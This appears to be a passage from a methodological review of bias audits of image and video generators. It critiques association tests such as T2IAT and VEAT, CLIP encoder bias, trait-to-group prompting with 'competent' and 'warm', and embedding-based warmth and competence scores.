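T2IAT's most surprising result comes from one of these unchecked comparisons. Pictures of light-skinned people scored 0.025 lower on pleasantness than those of dark-skinned people (d = −1.24, p = 0.019). Wang and colleagues took this at face value, as evidence that the generator strongly associates light skin with unpleasantness.

T2IAT's score of −0.025 could mean that the generator associates dark skin with pleasantness, but it could also arise from a stereotype against dark-skinned people. The test compares each group's neutral pictures with that group's own pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Suppose that adding "murder" to the prompt makes dark-skinned people look much more menacing but changes light-skinned people less. The neutral pictures of dark-skinned people might then have an average similarity of 0.80 to their pleasant versions and 0.75 to their unpleasant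 ones, a score of 0.05. For light-skinned people, the similarities might be 0.80 and 0.775, a score of 0.025. Subtracting the dark-skinned score from the light-skinned score gives −0.025, the same result the test found, so dark skin would appear more pleasant even though the generator made dark-skinned people more menacing.

These similarities are invented, and looking at the pictures would be the obvious way to find out what happened. The result also shows a problem with how researchers use such tests. If they treat expected results as confirmation and unexpected ones as discoveries, no result can show that the test is wrong. Wang and colleagues took the expected result for flowers as a sign that generators have human-like biases, but took the unexpected result for skin tone as a finding about this generator. They also wrote that their tiny, non-significant score for Judaism and Christianity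 overturns a religious stereotype documented in people.

An auditor could partly fix this problem by comparing both groups with the same pleasant and unpleasant pictures, as VEAT does, and by having people rate the pictures whenever a score is unexpected.

### Male doctors without a male score

Using the same comparison videos for everyone creates a different problem. Annotators judged that men appeared in more than 27 of the 30 VEAT videos for each of the occupations doctor, engineer and software developer. Yet the gender scores for these occupations were all below 0.5, and the score for doctors was −0.04, which leans slightly toward women.

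Sun and colleagues attribute the result to clothing and other objects that go with the job. The comparison videos came from prompts for a man's or a woman's face, with no occupation. If the women in them wore lighter clothes, or if CLIP associates medical clothing with women because it learned from many photographs of nurses, a video of a man in a white coat would be rated as more similar to the women's videos. When they replaced the comparison videos with videos of male and female doctors, the score for doctors rose above 0.8.

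This is essentially T2IAT's design, with the white coat now on both sides of the comparison. It suits an auditor who wants to know whether a generator's doctors look male, but it is less suitable for ranking doctors against librarians because each occupation has its own standard of comparison.

Sun and colleagues also had annotators count the men and the European Americans in their occupation and award videos. They report that the direction of VEAT's result matched the counts for the categories with significant bias. This comparison leaves out the cases where VEAT fails to detect a skew, such as doctors.

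The near-zero score for doctors also complicates the correlation of 0.93 between VEAT's gender scores and the share of men in each occupation. About 37% of American doctors are women, compared with 20% of software developers and 15% of engineers. Nearly all the videos for these occupations show men, so the score for doctors fits the workforce better than it fits the videos. CLIP may have learned from photographs which work clothes women often wear. In that case, some of the agreement with the workforce would come from CLIP rather than from Sora.

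### Stereotypes in the encoder

CLIP learns by matching web images with their captions, so it can pick up the same stereotypes as a generator. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The tests used ordinary images and text, with no generator involved. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the association went in the direction usually found in people.

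The tests that used only images are the closest to T2IAT and VEAT. On average, they placed flowers, musical instruments, women and European Americans nearer to pleasantness than insects, weapons, men and African Americans, respectively. VEAT's main results have the same directions. An auditor could therefore get results in those directions from how an encoder represents ordinary pictures of these groups.

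The size of the association depended heavily on the encoder's training data. Effect sizes were about 0.35 higher for models trained on the data behind OpenAI's original CLIP than for models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers replaced names with a generic "person". They were 0.61 higher for models trained on data that another neural network had filtered for quality, a difference that would by itself count as a medium effect in an audit. The encoder's architecture and size made no significant difference. *Data Matters Most* does find that encoder size matters, but the direction depends on the training data. Larger encoders had less gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP and more gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP, an open version trained on other data.

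The choice of encoder input can be arbitrary, and for age it reversed the result. Ghate and colleagues found that older people scored as more pleasant than younger people when images represented both the people and the attributes, but as less pleasant when text represented both. They suggest that the old-fashioned names in the text tests may be too rare for the models to represent well.

More accurate encoders also tend to produce larger scores on some tests. Among the image-only tests, the correlation between effect size and accuracy on 35 image tasks was 0.55 for flowers and insects, 0.81 for instruments and weapons, and 0.35 for race. The "downstream performance" in the paper's title means this accuracy, not biased behaviour. An auditor who switches to a more accurate encoder may therefore see a generator's score rise even though its pictures haven't changed.

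Encoder bias cannot fully explain the association scores, however. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, with standardised portraits and phrases naming the groups. Of six groups, Black women had the most negative associations, followed by Black men, while White men's were more positive than average. But in VEAT, African American women were much closer to pleasantness than European American men (d = 1.35), the opposite of what we would expect if the encoder were responsible. The comparison isn't exact, because the encoder study matched images with text and VEAT matches videos with videos, but it suggests that the videos themselves affect the scores.

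#### From encoder bias to biased behaviour

The same study provides the best evidence that an encoder's associations have consequences. The researchers used each model as a search engine, retrieving the 500 sentences closest to a portrait or the 500 images closest to a phrase. Searches using portraits with more negative association scores returned more negative words. Across 114 analyses, the average correlation between association scores and search results was 0.83.

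Both measures in this correlation come from the same embeddings, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The association score compares a portrait with 25 very positive and 25 very negative sentences, and the search ranks a larger set of similar sentences by closeness to the same portrait. Ghate and colleagues still found a much weaker correlation for some groups than for others. When they matched phrases with images in BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men.

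Research on word embeddings reached a much less encouraging conclusion. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that bias scores for embeddings do not correlate with bias in the applications that use them. It explains that researchers first used the word test to show that bias was present and only later began treating it as a predictor. Both findings can be right, because a search engine built directly on embeddings is likely to reproduce their associations, whereas a system with further training can learn its own. An image generator is more like the second case. Even when CLIP encodes the prompt, a separately trained network generates the image, so the generator has to be tested as well as the encoder.

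#### A preference for typical pictures

Encoders may also be biased towards pictures that look typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of generated pictures. One prompt describes an uneducated person in a study room with exactly one closed book on the desk. The correct picture in such a pair follows the prompt but shows someone who fits the stereotype less well. The other shows someone who fits it better but gets a detail wrong, such as the number of objects. A good measure of how well a picture matches its prompt should score the correct picture higher.

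For the pictures of people, human judges chose the correct one in 86% of pairs. CLIP's similarity score was higher for the correct picture in 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly in 51%. CLIP may simply be bad at counting books, in which case the stereotype determines which picture scores higher. That would still be a serious problem for an auditor, because the score would favour the stereotypical picture whenever CLIP couldn't otherwise tell which one was correct.

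This experiment compares pictures with text, so it doesn't directly show what happens when T2IAT or VEAT compares pictures with each other. It more clearly implies that auditors who use CLIP to discard pictures that don't match the prompt would tend to discard the less stereotypical ones and measure more bias in the rest. A similar effect might explain why models trained on automatically filtered data had the strongest associations.

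Roy and colleagues trained a replacement, ProtoScore, on pairs of this kind, and it reached 91% on new pictures of people. Its agreement with individual human choices was low after correcting for chance (κ = 0.23), partly because two judges who are each right about 90% of the time would agree on about 80% of pairs by chance alone. More importantly, ProtoScore learned to check whether pictures match prompts, so it can't replace CLIP in an association test. The published checks on older prompt-matching scores help little here, because Ross and colleagues left out all prompts that refer to people.

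#### Subtracting the encoder's share

Auditors could estimate the encoder's contribution by running the same test on real photographs. The photographs would need to show each group with similar expressions, clothes and backgrounds, as standardised portraits do. A rough estimate of the generator's contribution is then

gap in generated pictures − gap in matched photographs,

where each gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. If the gap is 0.030 for generated pictures and 0.020 for photographs, only 0.010 is left for the generator to explain. The gaps should be raw differences, because d divides by a spread that will differ between the two sets of pictures.

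The subtraction assumes that the encoder treats generated and real faces alike. Repeating the test with encoders trained on different data would show how much the result depends on that assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may add biases of its own, but neither they nor Sun and colleagues report a baseline from photographs.

### What does "freedom" look like?

The original IAT words were meant for people who understand them. Sun and colleagues had to turn them into videos, including hard-to-picture pleasant words such as "freedom" and "loyal" and unpleasant words such as "stink" and "grief".

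The embedding of the word "freedom" reflects the many contexts in which people use it, but a video of freedom has to show something in particular, such as a bird, a flag or a woman with her arms spread on a mountain. These choices affect the scores of everything the auditor compares with the videos. If Sora uses women to illustrate "caress", "love" and "friend", videos of women will lie closer to the pleasant set than videos of men, even if the men look equally pleasant. That would be a real association between women and affection, but it differs from portraying women as more pleasant. The scores for the OASIS themes could have a similar explanation, since lakes and rainbows may resemble a generator's videos of heaven or peace more than penguins do.

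Attribute pictures that people have already rated would be a better choice. In their tests of CLIP, Ghate and colleagues replaced the usual materials with OASIS images and with words that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of the effect sizes fell by 34% in the text-only tests, but by only about 5% overall. Poorly chosen words therefore account for some of the noise, though probably not most of it. Rated pictures also wouldn't show how the generator itself depicts pleasantness, which an auditor may want to know.

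### Too many pictures from too few words

Pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten pictures of "a person focusing on salary" contain less information than ten pictures from ten different prompts. T2IAT's permutation test doesn't account for this because it shuffles the pictures individually. VEAT's test does the same with videos.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If an auditor has n pictures, with m from each word, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of pictures from the same word, the effective number of independent pictures is

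n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

T2IAT's career test uses 80 pictures, ten for each of eight career words. If ρ is 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 15 independent pictures. Neither study reports ρ, so the true number could be much higher or lower than 15, but treating ρ as zero makes the p-values too small.

Shuffling whole words, with each word's pictures kept together, would fix this. The eight career words and eight family words can be divided into two equal sets in 12,870 ways, so the result could still be highly significant. VEAT's comparison of male terms such as "brother" with female terms such as "sister" has only five words on each side, which allows 252 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. For the skin-tone test, an auditor could swap the terms within each of its nine matched pairs, such as "light-skinned girl" and "dark-skinned girl". Anyone who still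 has the embeddings could redo these tests in minutes. VEAT's main comparisons of race and gender used only one prompt per group, so shuffling prompts would require new videos generated from several wordings.

### Do the proofs against the word test apply?

Several researchers have made mathematical criticisms of WEAT, the original word test, and some of these apply to pictures better than others. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) considers a word w that has no real association with either of two attribute words, x and y. In the embeddings it covers, the products w · x and w · y are then equal. But cosine similarity also divides by the length of each embedding, which depends on how often the word occurs. Suppose both products are 4 and the lengths of w, x and y are 2, 4 and 5. The similarities are then 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5 and 4/(2 ×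 5) = 0.4, so WEAT finds an association of 0.1 for a neutral word.

This proof relies on how older word embeddings encode word counts. CLIP's training directly adjusts cosine similarities, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Ethayarajh and colleagues' replacement measure, which doesn't divide by length, is also designed for the older embeddings.

Word frequency could still affect the scores. According to *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), word frequency tends to be confounded with positivity in word embeddings, and the apparent bias against Black names merely reflected their rarity in the text. A generator may likewise draw worse or stranger pictures for names that are rare in its training data. Matching the names on frequency would help control for this. But name rarity can't fully explain VEAT's race result, because prompts that stated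 the group directly gave a similar effect (1.13, compared with 1.04 for names).

Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that the choice of words can easily determine the result. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two scores, so d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. In their example, "door" is more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". Both results have a d of 2 and a reported p-value of zero. The p-value is zero only because the formula counts divisions of the target words that give a strictly larger difference, and there are only two possible divisions. T2IAT and VEAT avoid this extreme case by using far more pictures, but an auditor who can choose the attribute words freely could still search for a list that gives the desired answer. Publishing the list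 before making any pictures would prevent that.

The criticism by Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* applies more directly because it concerns the formula for d and holds for any embeddings. They prove that d can be zero even when individual items are clearly biased. For example, a generator that showed only men in pictures of both careers and families could get a d of zero for gender, because both sets would be equally associated with men. Reporting a one-group score for each set, as VEAT does for occupations, would reveal that association.

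Schröder and colleagues also show that a larger d does not always mean a clearer stereotype. In one experiment with a language model, the scores of stereotypically male and female jobs separated more cleanly with a smaller selection of jobs, yet d was lower. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists, but not for measuring its size.

*The SAME score* (2022) treats a high effect size as a reliable sign of bias and a low one as not very meaningful. Its point about low scores fits the results for doctors in VEAT and for science in T2IAT. Its claim about high scores is harder to extend to generators, because a high score establishes bias in the embeddings. T2IAT's d of −1.24 for skin tone shows that CLIP places the two sets of pictures differently, but someone has to look at the pictures to find out why.

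## What do prompts for a "competent" or "warm" person show?

Auditors can keep the encoder's stereotypes out of a test by counting people instead of comparing embeddings. In trait-to-group prompting, they ask the generator for "a competent person" without specifying a gender, then label the gender shown in each picture. People usually agree on these labels, so the counts are fairly reliable, but it is much harder to establish what they show about stereotypes.

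Psychologists usually name a group and ask which traits it has. Trait-to-group prompting names a trait and checks which group appears, an idea older than modern image generators. For *Competent Men and Warm Women* (2017), Otterbacher, Bates and Clough searched Bing for pictures of a "person" and of 68 kinds of person, such as an "intelligent person". They adapted a method from the 1930s, in which people pick from a list the traits that best describe an ethnic group. Among the photographs for "person", 42% showed men and 18% showed women, with the rest mostly mixed or unclear. "Competent", "intelligent" and "rational" returned more men than women in all four regional versions of Bing, while "warm", "emotional" and "sensitive" returned more women. Other traits fitted the stereotype less well. "Friendly" and "caring" were neutral, "self-confident" leaned towards women, and "gullible" and "lazy"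 leaned towards men.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, prompted OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with adjectives from the same published list and kept 50 pictures of people for each prompt. "Person" produced 70% men, "intelligent" and "rational" produced only men, and "warm" and "affectionate" produced at least as many women as men. But "gullible", "moral" and "reliable" also produced only men. An all-male result for "intelligent" is therefore weak evidence of a specific link between men and competence, unless the auditor also knows the results for unrelated adjectives.

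### Sixteen pairs of opposites

In *A Friendly Face*, Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Isar Nejadgholi compared 16 pairs of opposite adjectives from the ABC model, the rival to the warmth and competence model. Six pairs concerned agency (such as "powerless" and "powerful"), four beliefs ("religious" and "science-oriented") and six communion ("dishonest" and "sincere"). In October 2022 they made 408 portraits with each of three generators (DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5). Each set had 12 portraits for each adjective and 24 for the neutral prompt "portrait of a person".

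The three researchers labelled every picture themselves. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 for gender, depending on the generator. It was only 0.54 to 0.76 for age and 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour, partly because the lighting varied. Real differences were therefore harder to detect in skin colour than in gender.

The researchers predicted from surveys of North American stereotypes that high-agency words would produce more men, older people and lighter skin. They expected high-communion words to produce more women, older people and lighter skin, and progressive words to produce younger people and lighter skin. The table lists every dimension on which the two poles differed significantly.

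| | Gender | Skin colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Agency and communion as predicted | Beliefs as predicted | Agency as predicted, communion reversed |
| DALL·E 2 | None | Communion reversed | Beliefs as predicted, agency and communion reversed |
| Stable Diffusion | Communion as predicted | Beliefs as predicted, communion reversed | Beliefs as predicted |

Of 24 predictions, 8 held, 5 were significantly reversed and 11 showed no clear difference. None of the reversals involved gender. The reversals for skin colour came from words such as "threatening" and "dishonest", which tended to produce lighter-skinned people. OpenAI had adjusted DALL·E 2 to diversify the people it generated, which might explain the result there, but Stable Diffusion showed the same reversal. Stereotypes might also be missing because people who caption pictures on the web often leave out what they take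 for granted.

Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and 12 pictures per adjective are too few for firm conclusions. Their most consistent result was that the word "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three generators.

Stable Diffusion drew mostly women for "a person" but mostly men when the prompt included a trait, whether or not the trait was favourable. An auditor who compared only "person" with "powerful person" could mistake this general effect of adding an adjective for a stereotype about power.

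### "Competent" and "warm" in 2025

The most careful test of the words "competent" and "warm" is *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026). The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They made 1,344 pictures with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, in two waves about four weeks apart in March and April 2025. Every prompt began "color portrait photograph of a", followed by "person", "competent person", "warm person", "man" or "woman".

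The first three endings produced 576 pictures, 64 for each combination of prompt and generator. One researcher labelled the gender in all of them. Another labelled a fifth of them and agreed every time. The table shows how many pictures were of women.

| | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 31 of 64 (48.4%) | 29 of 64 (45.3%) | 18 of 64 (28.1%) |
| Midjourney | 54 of 64 (84.4%) | 56 of 64 (87.5%) | 27 of 64 (42.2%) |
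| Stable Diffusion | 56 of 64 (87.5%) | 52 of 64 (81.3%) | 0 of 64 (0%) |
| Total | 141 of 192 (73.4%) | 137 of 192 (71.4%) | 45 of 192 (23.4%) |

Weinmann and colleagues predicted that "person" would produce mostly men, but it produced mostly women. They also predicted that "warm" would raise the share of women, but it made no significant difference (p = 0.648). Their third prediction, that "competent" would produce more men, clearly held. Because "warm" barely changed the counts, the change for "competent" can't be a general effect of adding an adjective, of the kind seen in the older version of Stable Diffusion.

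With "competent" in the prompt, the share of men rose from 26.6% to 76.6%, a large change for one word. The paper reports that a man was 9.03 times more likely to appear, but 9.03 is an odds ratio, and the share became a little under three times as large. The odds are the number of men divided by the number of women, and they rose from 51/141 to 147/45.

### Which generator is more biased?

Stable Diffusion clearly did worst, since it drew no women when prompted for a "competent" person. The other two generators are harder to rank because their order depends on the baseline.

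| | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Women for "competent person" | 28.1% | 42.2% |
| Test against an even split | p < 0.001 | p = 0.260 |
| Women for "person" | 48.4% | 84.4% |
| Odds ratio for men, "competent" against "person" | 2.4 | 7.4 |

Against an even split, DALL·E 3 is clearly biased towards men and Midjourney is not. Against each generator's own default, the order reverses. For Midjourney, the odds ratio is

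(37/27) / (10/54) ≈ 7.4,

and for DALL·E 3 it is

(46/18) / (33/31) ≈ 2.4.

If the pictures are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the ratios are about 3.2 to 17 for Midjourney and 1.2 to 5.0 for DALL·E 3. The difference between the ratios is only just significant (p ≈ 0.05), so the data show the reversal but don't firmly establish it.

Weinmann and colleagues compare "competent person" with "person" for the three generators combined, but they compare each generator separately with an even split of men and women. This is why they report no overrepresentation of men in Midjourney, even though adding "competent" to the prompt halved the share of women in its images.

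Each baseline suits a different question. Someone illustrating a brochure about competent people will want to know whether women appear as often as men, and can compare the images with an even split. Someone who wants to know whether the generator associates competence with men needs to compare them with the images it produces by default. By the first standard, adding "competent" improved Midjourney's results, which went from 34 points above an even split to 8 points below it.

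Using the generator's own default as the baseline also removes some effects of the wording. Weinmann and colleagues suspect that "color portrait" may itself favour women, which would explain the surplus of women for "person". *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which tested hospital professions, found that the share of men among FLUX's cardiologists ranged from 43% to 96% depending on how the prompt asked for a portrait. If "color portrait" changes the odds by the same factor in every prompt, its effect cancels out of the odds ratio but still distorts a comparison with an even split.

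An even gender split is still a common baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested its counts against 50%. Men appeared in 93.0% of pictures for stereotypically male professions, 22.5% for stereotypically female ones and 68.3% for the rest. The male professions look more skewed than the female ones when measured from 50% (43 points against 27.5), but less skewed when measured from 68.3% (about 25 points against 46).

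#### A default is not one number

An auditor can compare a generator with its own default only if they know what that default is. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 400 pictures for each of four neutral prompts with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, then used software to label gender.

| Share of men | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
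| "A human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "An individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "A person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "Someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

If GPT Image 1.5 drew 80% men for "a competent person", the odds ratio for men would be about 2.3 with "a person" as the baseline and 10.5 with "someone". With "a human being" it would be about 0.03, so competence would appear to favour women. The sensible baseline is the prompt that differs only by the trait word, here "a person". That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the images for "a person" are the generator's true default for depicting a human being.

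The default may also reflect a company's corrections. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women for "person" may come from attempts to reduce bias. If a correction applied to "person" but not to "competent person", the odds ratio would partly measure how far the correction extends. Users would still get the skewed pictures, but the difference between the two prompts couldn't be attributed entirely to the word "competent".

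#### Comparing a trait with its opposite

An auditor could also skip the neutral prompt and compare "competent" with "incompetent", as Fraser's team did with its pairs. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, show how much this might change the conclusion. They prompted four recent generators with 70 favourable descriptions and their 70 opposites, making 28,000 pictures. Men made up 81.2% of the pictures of "a successful person" and 82.3% of those for "ambitious", which looks like a clear stereotype next to the average of 60.6% for all the favourable descriptions.

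But the unfavourable descriptions averaged 84.8% men. If "an unsuccessful person" is close to that average, the generators show unsuccessful people as men at least as often as successful people, and the pair gives no evidence that they associate success with men. An older test, *New Job, New Gender?* (2024), similarly found that the words that most strongly moved Midjourney's pictures from women towards men were "rude", "grumpy" and "nasty". Generators may produce men for many unflattering descriptions, perhaps because flattering pictures of women are common on the web.

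Weinmann and colleagues did not test the prompt "incompetent person". If that prompt also produced mostly men, adding "competent" would still reduce the number of women a user sees, but a stereotype about who is capable would be a less likely explanation.

#### Leaving out the neutral prompt

Comparing "warm" directly with "competent" can produce a false finding about warmth. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), which funded the 2025 study, makes this comparison in its blog post *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*. The post reports that prompts for a "competent" person produce mostly men and that "warm" almost reverses the ratio, and it presents this as men appearing competent and women appearing warm.

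The percentages are right, but "person" without any trait gave 73.4% women, slightly more than the 71.4% for "warm", so the whole contrast comes from "competent". A reader of the post would reasonably conclude that the generators associate women with warmth, the hypothesis the study failed to support.

### What does the trait word mean to a generator?

The ambiguity of "warm" may explain why it showed no effect. *A Friendly Face* replaced "warm" and "cold" with "friendly" and "unfriendly" because the original words were too ambiguous: "cold" could produce someone who was physically freezing. Weinmann and colleagues kept "warm" and acknowledge that it may have produced people in woolly hats. If so, their test provides little evidence about warmth in the psychological sense.

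The share of women also had little room to rise in two of the generators, since about 85% of their pictures for "person" already showed women. DALL·E 3 is more informative because it started near an even split, and its share of women fell slightly. Even there, 64 pictures per prompt are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is compatible with an increase from 48% women to about 62%.

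Naik and Nushi's result with DALL·E 2 did go in the expected direction, from 30% women for "person" to at least 50% for "warm". This could be because the generators differ, or because the older one started with far fewer women. Replacing "warm" with "friendly" would avoid pictures of people in woolly hats but would still leave out trustworthiness. An auditor could run several warmth words and ask viewers whether the people in the pictures look kind, trustworthy or just dressed for cold weather.

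"Competent" has a less obvious problem. In workplace safety rules, a "competent person" is someone qualified to identify hazards, so some captions containing the phrase may accompany photos taken at construction sites. Nobody has tested whether this affects the generated pictures.

A trait word can also lead a generator to depict a particular occupation. In De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' study, 62.8% of the pictures for "successful" showed a man in a suit at an office desk. People in an earlier survey had associated success with a much wider range of situations, including athletic training and exams. The generators may therefore show men partly because they depict success as office work, in which case the count reflects a stereotype about office workers as well as one about success. Weinmann and colleagues asked for portraits without naming an occupation, but a generator can still add clothes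 that imply one, such as a suit.

Grammar can have an even stronger effect in languages other than English. *Beyond Content* (2025) compared prompts in grammatically gendered languages with equivalent English prompts. For personal traits whose French word is masculine, FLUX drew men in 87% of pictures from the French prompts and 20% from the English ones. An auditor who translated the prompts and counted men could easily mistake the effect of French grammar for a French stereotype.

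### Competent women or women's competence?

Even with a perfect trait word and an agreed baseline, trait-to-group prompting measures the share of women among pictures of competent people, whereas the usual stereotype concerns how competent women seem. One of these quantities can favor women while the other favors men.

Suppose a generator draws 100 people for a neutral prompt and viewers say who looks competent. The numbers here are invented:

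| | Look competent | Don't look competent | Total | Share who look competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 32 | 48 | 80 | 40% |
| Men | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 | 48% |

A woman in these pictures is only half as likely as a man to look competent. Women still make up two-thirds of the competent-looking people in the first column (32 of 48), but this is only because the generator draws so many women, and it doesn't show that the generator favours them.

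Comparing with the default helps here. By Bayes' rule,

(women's odds among the competent) / (women's odds by default) = P(competent | woman) / P(competent | man).

In the example, the women's odds fall from 80/20 = 4 to 32/16 = 2. The ratio is 0.5, which matches 40% divided by 80%. The generator's default is therefore the better baseline for measuring the stereotype, which a comparison with an even split would miss.

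But the formula assumes that "competent person" acts as a filter, selecting the competent-looking people from those the generator would have drawn anyway. The 2025 counts make that hard to believe. Under this assumption, men in Midjourney's neutral portraits would have to be 7.4 times as likely as women to look competent, so at most about 14% of the women could look competent. For Stable Diffusion, none of the women could. More likely, the word changes the whole picture, including the clothes, the setting and the person. If so, the odds ratio measures how much the word increases the odds of drawing a man, and we still don't know how competent the women in the neutral pictures look.

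The comparison with human stereotypes has the same gap, because ratings of groups don't show whom people picture when given a trait. Fiske and colleagues' American participants placed women in a group that scored fairly high on both competence and warmth, but they might still have pictured a man if asked to imagine a competent person. A fairer human benchmark for trait-to-group prompting would be the number of men and women people describe when asked to do this.

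### Faces, smiles and tilted heads

The reversal doesn't apply to the other 768 pictures in the 2025 study, because their prompts named a man or a woman and the researchers then examined the portrait. Weinmann and colleagues measured three features that earlier research had linked to women's subordination: facial prominence (the share of the picture that the face takes up), smiling, and a sideways tilt of the head. People tend to see someone with a more prominent face as more competent, while smiling and head tilt can make a person seem less dominant.

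| | Men | Women | Where the difference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face as a share of the picture | 13% | 10% | DALL·E 3 and Midjourney |
| Curvature of the lips when smiling | 14.0° | 16.6° | DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion |
| Sideways head tilt | 5.6° | 7.7° | DALL·E 3, and slightly in Stable Diffusion |

The researchers had planned to record only whether each person smiled. This was useless because everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's portraits, 97.3% did in Stable Diffusion's, and only two people did in Midjourney's. The researchers instead measured the curve of the lips and left Midjourney out. This change of plan is easy to justify, and the gender difference in lip curve is large, about 0.8 standard deviations.

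Whether people smile also depends heavily on the prompt. In the workplace scenes in *The Digital Mirror*, DALL·E 3 gave both men and women mostly neutral expressions, though women were more likely to smile widely. In Ideogram's scenes, 74.5% of women and 33.3% of men smiled. Counting smiles would therefore show a large gender gap in Ideogram's workplaces but none in DALL·E 3's portraits, even though the women in those portraits smile more intensely.

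Head tilt also differed between generators, which accounted for about 41% of its variation. The overall gender gap in tilt was modest (d = 0.35) and came mostly from DALL·E 3. The generators that left women out did not necessarily portray them worst. Stable Diffusion drew no women when prompted for a competent person, but it was the only generator to give women's faces as much room as men's.

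## Can software score the warmth and competence of a picture?

An auditor who wants to know how competent a generator makes women look has to name women in the prompt and then judge competence in the pictures. This is group-to-trait scoring, and it matches the surveys behind the stereotype content model. Judging competence is much harder than labelling gender, and human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to get warmth and competence scores from software.

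### A line from cold to warm

The most direct method was first developed for words. In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) built a warmth scale from word embeddings. One end was the average embedding of words such as "cold" and "selfish", and the other was the average for words such as "friendly" and "sincere". They built a competence scale the same way, running from words such as "lazy" and "stupid" to words such as "confident" and "smart". They checked both scales on 3,159 other words. With the best of five sets of embeddings, 85% of the warmth words and 86% of the competence words fell on the correct side, but with some of the other sets the figure was only about 73%. They also used stereotypes written by crowdworkers to place 24 groups on the two scales, and 67% of the groups had the combination of high or low warmth and competence that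 surveys had predicted.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, use CLIP to apply the same idea to pictures. Let I be the embedding of a picture, z₊ the average embedding of the warm prompts and z₋ that of the cold prompts. Then

warmth score = I · (z₊ − z₋) / ‖z₊ − z₋‖.

If every embedding has length 1, this score equals the picture's average similarity to the warm prompts minus its average similarity to the cold ones, divided by the distance between z₊ and z₋. If that distance is 0.5, a picture with average similarities of 0.22 to the warm prompts and 0.20 to the cold ones scores 0.04. Another picture, with 0.25 and 0.24, scores 0.02, although it is more similar to the warm prompts.

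That may look perverse, but there is a good reason to subtract. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured how close CLIP places trait words to 18,000 artificial faces, in which a single feature could change while the others stayed the same. If CLIP treated two traits as opposites, its similarity to one should fall as its similarity to the other rises, giving a correlation near −1. These are the correlations they found:

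| Opposite traits | As the smile changes | As the lighting changes | As the head turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful vs powerless | −0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Friendly vs unfriendly | −0.54 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Progressive vs conservative | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Changes in lighting and pose mostly raised or lowered the scores for opposite adjectives together, which Hausladen and colleagues interpret as a change in how legible the face is to CLIP. A score based on warm words alone would therefore partly measure the lighting. Subtracting the score for cold words removes most of this effect, but it may leave a small difference between two large numbers, because CLIP also places opposite adjectives close together.

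The warm and cold prompts may be further apart than the competent and incompetent ones, so the formula does not put the warmth and competence scores on a common scale. An auditor can conclude from them that one group's pictures are warmer than another's, but not that a group looks warmer than it looks competent.

### Describing the picture first

An auditor can also ask a vision-language model to describe the picture and then score the description. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, using eight models and 18,360 generated pictures of people at work. The pictures came in matched sets that varied the person's gender and race and the colour of the scene, and the models were told to "Describe this person objectively." The study tested the models that wrote the descriptions, but the procedure would be the same for testing a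 generator.

For each description, they calculated its similarity to the average of several warm words (w) and of several competent words (c). The two averages also resemble each other, with a similarity of d, so the researchers corrected for the overlap:

warmth = (w − d·c) / (1 − d²)

competence = (c − d·w) / (1 − d²).

As a side effect, the correction can lower a person's competence score when their description becomes friendlier, even if the description stays just as close to the competent words. Suppose d is 0.6 and a description has a similarity of 0.30 to both sets of words, which gives it 0.19 on each trait. If a friendlier description raises w to 0.35 and leaves c at 0.30, warmth rises to 0.27 but competence falls to 0.14.

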